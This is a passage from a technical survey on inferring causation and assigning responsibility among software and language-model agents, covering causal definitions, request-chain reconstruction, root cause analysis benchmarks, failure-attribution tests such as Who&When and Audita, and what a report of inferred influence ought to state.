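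*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) turns a structural causal model into a game in which the agents choose their acts in order. It proves that a group's acts are a cause of an outcome, under the 2015 version, if and only if the group had a strategy to avoid the outcome while everyone else acted as the model prescribes. When A and B each sell 10 at once, neither could have avoided the halt alone, but together they could have. In the paper's example, a driver is distracted, a detection system notices an obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes. Both the detection and the braking are but-for causes of there being no collision.

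Other researchers read causes directly from a time-ordered history. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, start from an earlier definition in which the primary cause is the act that made the effect true, if the effect then stayed true until the end of the history. In the third halt, that is A's order. Earlier acts that made the primary cause possible count as indirect causes, which can produce surprising results. If a power plant's cooling system fails, an engineer repairs it and it fails again, the repair is an indirect cause of the final failure, because the system had to be working before it could fail again.

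Khan and colleagues extend this approach to effects that build up over time, such as a reactor core overheating some time after a pipe bursts. They also prove that their definition matches a modified but-for test, in which the investigator removes both the cause and the acts it pre-empted. If the investigator removes both A's order and B's rejected order from the third halt, the market stays open. The earlier definition assumes that acts happen one at a time, which suits an exchange that processes orders in sequence but not two orders that count at the same instant.

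When outcomes are partly random, responsibility can depend on how much each act raised the probability of the outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) considers two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.12, so not braking added 0.88. The method divides this 0.88 with the Shapley value, which averages how much each car's failure to brake adds to the risk over every order in which the failures could be counted. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had the better chance of stopping.

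Shapley shares always add up to the avoidable risk, so A and B get 1/2 each whether they sell 6 each, when both orders were necessary, or 10 each, when either was enough. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases, giving them 1 each in the first and 1/2 each in the second. Mu and Najib's method also cannot use evidence about the particular day, such as tyre marks showing that the second car could not have stopped, because it evaluates the strategies that the agents chose.

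### The cost of searching for causes

The three halts take a few lines of arithmetic, but larger cases can be very hard to compute. Three agents that each act 20 times produce 60 acts, which form 1,770 pairs, 34,220 sets of three and about 5.5 million sets of five, any of which might be a joint cause. For each set, the investigator may also have to try many combinations of frozen variables.

Halpern proves that checking whether a single act is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large model. Checking a joint cause is harder, because the investigator must also show that no smaller set would do. Checking causes under the 2005 version is in a harder complexity class than either, because every imagined case has to pass part (b) for all the subsets. These results describe the worst case, and a market with few agents and simple rules may be much easier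 to check.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces the computation needed by using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of acts and concentrates on the more promising ones. It then calculates responsibility from the causes the search finds. If the search stops early, it can miss the smallest change that would have made an agent's act decisive, and so underestimate the agent's responsibility. Programs such as AUDITA, which apply the 2015 version to the logs of language-model agents, can make the same error if they do not search every combination.

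In a dispute, A's owner has more to prove than the accuser. The accuser needs to present only one alternative act and one set of frozen variables, which the owner can check by solving the equations once. To clear A completely, the owner has to rule out every such combination, including those in which A's act is only part of a cause.

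## How well inference does when the true record is known

Researchers can measure the accuracy of an inference method by withholding the true record from it and comparing its results with that record. They have done this most directly with software services, and more recently with language-model agents. A score means little unless it is compared with that of random guessing, because several published methods do no better.

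### Rebuilding request chains from timing

A large website usually consists of many small programs, called microservices, that call one another to answer a user's request. Monitoring tools can log the start and end of every call without changing the programs, but they cannot show which incoming request caused a particular outgoing call, because a busy service handles many requests at once. Developers can preserve this link by passing an identifier from each request to the calls it triggers. *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 20% of enterprise applications supported this in 2021.

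TraceWeaver, the system they built, infers the missing links in these steps:

1. It learns the call graph, meaning which services each service calls and in what order. Operators replay requests one at a time in a test environment, so each outgoing call has only one possible cause. They also delay some calls artificially, to see which others have to wait.
2. For each live request, it lists the outgoing calls whose timing and order fit the call graph.
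3. It estimates how long the service usually takes between receiving a request and making each call.
4. It assigns calls to requests so that the delays are as probable as possible overall and no call belongs to two requests.
5. It estimates the delays again from this assignment and repeats the process until the result settles.

Suppose a service usually calls its database 10 milliseconds after a request arrives, with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. Two requests arrive at 0 and 5 milliseconds, and the service calls the database at 12 and 14. Matching the calls to the requests in order gives delays of 12 and 9, and the crossed match gives 14 and 7. If delays are normally distributed, the in-order match is about 12 times as likely as the crossed one. If the requests arrive at 0 and 1 and the calls go out at 10 and 12, the in-order match is only about 1.6 times as likely. Matching therefore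 becomes unreliable when the gaps between requests are shorter than the usual variation in the delay.

Ashok and colleagues ran three applications with 6 to 14 services each, recorded the true chains with an ordinary tracing tool, and gave their method, TraceWeaver, only the timings and the call graph. It was 93% accurate, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. They also tested it on production records from Alibaba's 15 most common call graphs. Alibaba had kept only 0.5% of requests, which left wide gaps between them and made matching easy, so they moved the arrivals closer together by factors of up to 15,000 without changing the services' delays. TraceWeaver was 80% to 99% accurate on these records.

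Every method became less accurate as load increased. One earlier method, which assumes that a thread finishes one request before starting another, was 80% accurate at low load on the test applications, but its accuracy fell quickly as load rose. Ashok and colleagues consider TraceWeaver's accuracy still usable at the highest loads they tried. *FlowScope* proposes a rival method on the grounds that current tools of this kind often produce distorted chains when services handle requests concurrently, especially when a service starts other work without waiting for a call to finish.

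This task is much easier than inferring influence between independent agents. The call graph already shows which other services are called when a service receives a request, so TraceWeaver only has to match each call to the request that led to it. An investigator of the kettle market does not know whether B responds to A at all, and B may change its price for reasons that do not appear in the trace. The investigator also cannot run B alone in a test environment to learn its usual delays. An owner investigating their own agents could do this, so TraceWeaver's results are a better guide to that case than to a public marketplace.

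### Finding the faulty service

Engineers also try to infer the links themselves. When a system fails, they build a causal graph from its measurements, such as processor load and response time, then follow it back to the service where the failure began. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested nine ways of building the graph and 21 ways of finding the faulty service.

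The first test was to recover graphs from simulated data. The best F1 score was 0.54 with 10 series and 0.38 with 50. Ignoring the direction of the links raised the best scores to 0.76 and 0.48, so finding the direction was a large part of the difficulty. PC and FCI, the search algorithms described earlier, did best overall. On one set of graphs with 50 series and 100 true links, the Granger test averaged 463 mistakes, counting missing, extra and reversed links. Chance alone would produce about 120 false links at a 5% threshold. Many of the other mistakes were probably indirect links.

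The researchers then ran three real applications and injected faults, such as a memory leak or a slow network, into chosen services. Each method ranked the services by suspicion. A method's score is the chance that the faulty service appears among its top k suspects, averaged over k from 1 to 5. These are the scores on the largest application, which has 64 services, averaged here over five kinds of fault.

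| Method | Given the exact time of the failure | Given a time 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.07 | Time not used |
| Granger graph | 0.06 | Time not used |
| PC graph | 0.10 | Time not used |
| FCI graph | 0.11 | Time not used |
| CausalRCA, a graph learned by a neural network | 0.25 | Time not used |
| CIRCA, a PC graph with a before-and-after test | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| NSigma, a before-and-after test without a graph | 0.79 | 0.05 |
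| BARO, a before-and-after test using medians | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Pham and colleagues believe they were the first to include random choice as a baseline, and most methods built on a discovered graph did little better than it. The tests that did best look for the service whose measurements changed most after the failure, without inferring any links. An investigator could use the same idea to find which agent's behaviour changed when a market went wrong, but it would not show how the change spread. The experiment also suits these tests, because a fault such as a processor overload shows up directly in the measurements of the service that has it.

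The last column shows how much the results depend on knowing when the failure began. If the assumed start time is 60 seconds late, the "before" data include a minute of failure. This probably inflates the estimate of normal variation that NSigma uses for comparison, but it hardly changes BARO's medians.

Simulated data can also mislead about how well a method works. RCD, another method in the comparison, scored 0.89 on data from its own developers' simulator but 0.28 on data from another team's, both with 10 series. CausalRCA scored 0.97 for processor faults in one real application and 0.10 on RCD's simulated data. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), which includes the evaluation as a chapter, repeats the warning that synthetic results may not carry over to real systems.

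### When the cause is not among the suspects

A method can attribute an outcome only to causes that its model includes. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested this with software agents that resolve payment problems. In its example, a payment has settled, but the message announcing it gets lost. The agent checks, sees the payment still listed as pending and closes the case, so the customer has paid but never receives the goods.

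Sharma planted the cause of a loss in each of 545 simulated cases. The cause was lost or delayed messages in 365 cases and the agent's own decisions in the other 180. He compared methods that change the agent's steps, as the replay methods described earlier do, with methods that also repair individual messages.

| Method | One faulty message (169 cases) | Two faults, both needed (126) | Two faults, either enough (70) | Agent at fault (180) |
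|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's steps only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Repair messages one at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros in the first row follow from the method's design, as Sharma points out, because a model that leaves out messages cannot identify one as a cause. Similarly, an investigator who lists two sellers as possible causes and omits the news feed will always blame a seller. In the experiment, the method attributed to the agents $114,383 of losses that the messages had caused, and correcting the steps it identified recovered none of the money. The perfect scores in the other rows come from scripted agents that can be replayed exactly, so inference would be harder with language-model agents.

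An earlier version of Sharma's test was too easy. The only faults in each case were the ones that caused the loss, so a rule that blamed the earliest faulty message scored 100%. After he added harmless faults as decoys, a similar rule found the cause in 7% of the cases with one responsible message.

### Reading complete logs of agents' failures

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test for language-model agents. It contains 184 complete logs of failed tasks, and human experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. According to Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026), the best results from the original test were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

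Later methods do better. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on the benchmark's two parts: 58 logs from a hand-designed system, which tend to be long, and 126 logs from algorithm-generated systems. All the methods in this table except random choice also received the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, designed systems | Step, designed systems | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
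|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Language model reads the whole log once | 50% | 5% | 61% | 13% |
| Statistics from repeated replays | 62% | 41% | 56% | 24% |
| Small model trained on synthetic failures | 75% | 29% | 77% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, causal graph built from the log | 78% | 29% | 77% | 52% |

A random choice finds the right agent 24% of the time and the right step 14% of the time, weighted by the number of logs. The original methods were well above chance for the agent but no better than chance for the step. The newer ones are clearly better at both, but on the long logs even the best finds the right step less than half the time. That method replays the task many times and uses six to eight times as much compute as Wang and colleagues' method.

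Wang and colleagues' method named the right agent in 72% and 69% of the logs in the two parts when it was not given the correct answer, which an investigator may not know. If the investigator also had to infer the links, the errors would compound. If the links were inferred correctly 93% of the time, as TraceWeaver did for software, and the right agent was then named 77% of the time, both steps would succeed about 72% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The links would probably be inferred correctly less often for independent agents in a market.

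Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied causal discovery to these logs in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, and report up to 36.2% accuracy in predicting the critical step. Their method assumes that the causal graph has no loops, and they acknowledge that it is limited when agents respond to each other repeatedly, which is normal in a shared environment.

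Some answers scored as errors may be reasonable disagreements with the benchmark. In one log that Wang and colleagues describe, the coordinating agent notes that a place must be within a five-minute walk, and the web-searching agent ignores this. Either agent could be at fault, but the benchmark accepts only one answer. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose job was to check or coordinate stayed silent during the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. The scores therefore measure agreement with the experts' choice of a single culprit, though other agents may share responsibility.

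### Replaying incidents whose causes are known

Du and Chen's own system, Audita, relies on a richer record than an ordinary log. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on, so the record contains the links between messages. After an incident, Audita discards commands that never took effect and applies the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition of causation to the rest. It then reruns the incident without each supposed cause to check whether the harm disappears. It also checks whether each agent broke a duty registered in advance, such as a rule for how one agent must combine the others' answers.

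In one test, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school maths problems, and the researchers planted errors. They reran the incidents to find each agent's true degree of responsibility. The responsibility error is the total difference between the true and reported degrees.

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge reading the log | 0.589 |
| Replay with one step changed at a time | 0.408 |
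| Audita without the duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 |
| Audita | 0.159 |

The gap between the judge and Audita overstates the value of causal analysis. The judge had to name one culprit, but in 138 of the 145 incidents a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so no single name could be fully correct. The true degrees of responsibility also took each agent's duties into account. Without the duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time, so its advantage over that method comes from knowing them. Competitors in a market seldom have such duties towards each other. On the smallest of the three models tested, Shapley shares had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

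Audita's advantage also disappeared when it could not rerun events. On the Who&When logs, a text-only version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, while judges running on the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well read logs better.

A second test used simulated factory accidents based on 42 public reports of accidents with robots. Audita recovered the planted responsibility exactly, but it had the advantage of being able to rerun a deterministic simulator. The more useful result came from pairs of accidents with identical logs. In one accident of each pair, two commands could each have caused the harm. In the other, a safety lock had stopped the second command before it did anything. A method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both and be wrong about one. An investigator has the same problem with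 a trade history that omits rejected orders.

Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents that nobody had caused. Audita never named a culprit, but the language-model judges named one every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, the only failure was that an agent had not sent a required stop command. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the silent agent was on their list of suspects.

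The test closest to inference from shared environments left 31% of the agents' coordination unrecorded. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not assign too much to any agent in 1,200 simulated cases. This is because Audita assigns responsibility only when a recorded path connects an agent's command to the harm. An investigator who fills the gaps with inferred links recovers some of the missing responsibility but loses this protection, because an inferred link can be false.

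The record must also be genuine. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the error rose to 0.365 and an innocent agent was blamed in all 450 attempts. Forgeries did not change the verdict on the signed record. Most public traces are unsigned, and for a time anyone could edit posts on Moltbook.

All this evidence comes from simulations and laboratory pipelines, not physical robots or commercial systems. Audita also handles only harms that happen at a definite moment. It cannot analyze a slow rise in prices to which many agents contribute unless someone defines a threshold that the price crosses. Its computing time doubles with each additional suspect command, and an analysis limited to one second can handle about eight.

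### What a report of inferred influence should state

These tests suggest what a reader needs in order to judge a claim of influence. The kettle market can serve as an example, with invented results:

| The report states | For the kettle sellers |
|---|---|
| The claim | From 1 to 31 March, changes in shop A's price, read on the product page, changed shop B's price within ten minutes. |
| The rival explanations, and how each was tested | Shared costs: the link remains on days of equal cost. Shared operator: not ruled out, because no ownership records were available. |
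| The error rate on cases with known answers | The method found 160 of 200 planted cases of influence. |
| The result on no-influence controls | It wrongly reported influence in 10 of 200 pairs that shared costs but ignored each other. |
| When the method declines to answer | It gives no verdict on a seller with fewer than 50 price changes. |

Investigators should say whether a claim of influence concerns a habit, the strength of a response or a single event. If they also assign blame, they should give the standard of conduct they applied. When Du and Chen changed only the agents' duties and kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

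Investigators should also report rival explanations they could not test. The output of Sharma's agent-only method did not show that the messages had been left out, so a reader would have had to know what its model contained to notice.

Cases with known answers should resemble the case under investigation. A marketplace operator can run a few sellers with known rules among the real ones, and a company can hide part of its own agents' call record and try to infer the hidden part. These test cases should include agents that could be suspected of influence but had none, for the reason Sharma found.

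The chance that a particular finding is wrong also depends on how common influence is, so it differs from the method's error rate. Suppose that 19 of the 380 ordered pairs in the marketplace with 20 sellers involve real influence. With the invented error rates, a method detects 80% of real influence and gives false alarms for 5% of the other pairs. It would find about 15 of the 19 real cases and wrongly report about 18 of the other 361 pairs, so more than half of its findings would be false. The report should therefore estimate how common influence is, or show how the result changes under different assumptions.

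The no-influence controls must include the common causes that make real cases difficult. Two sellers with unrelated prices are too easy a control, because almost any test will correctly find no influence between them. The number of controls also matters. A test that raises no false alarms in 300 controls probably has a true false-alarm rate below 1%, but if it raises none in 20, the rate could still be as high as 14%.

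Finally, a method needs a way to give no answer. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has a language model check each possible error against the whole log and decide whether the log supports it, contradicts it, or gives too little evidence either way. The method looks for a responsible agent only when the log supports the error. TraceWeaver calculates a confidence score for each service, which is the share of requests that received their best-scoring match. This score had a correlation of 0.89 with the true accuracy, so an operator can use it to tell where the inferred chains are unreliable. A report should give both the share of cases in which the method declined to answer and its accuracy on the rest, since a method can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases.
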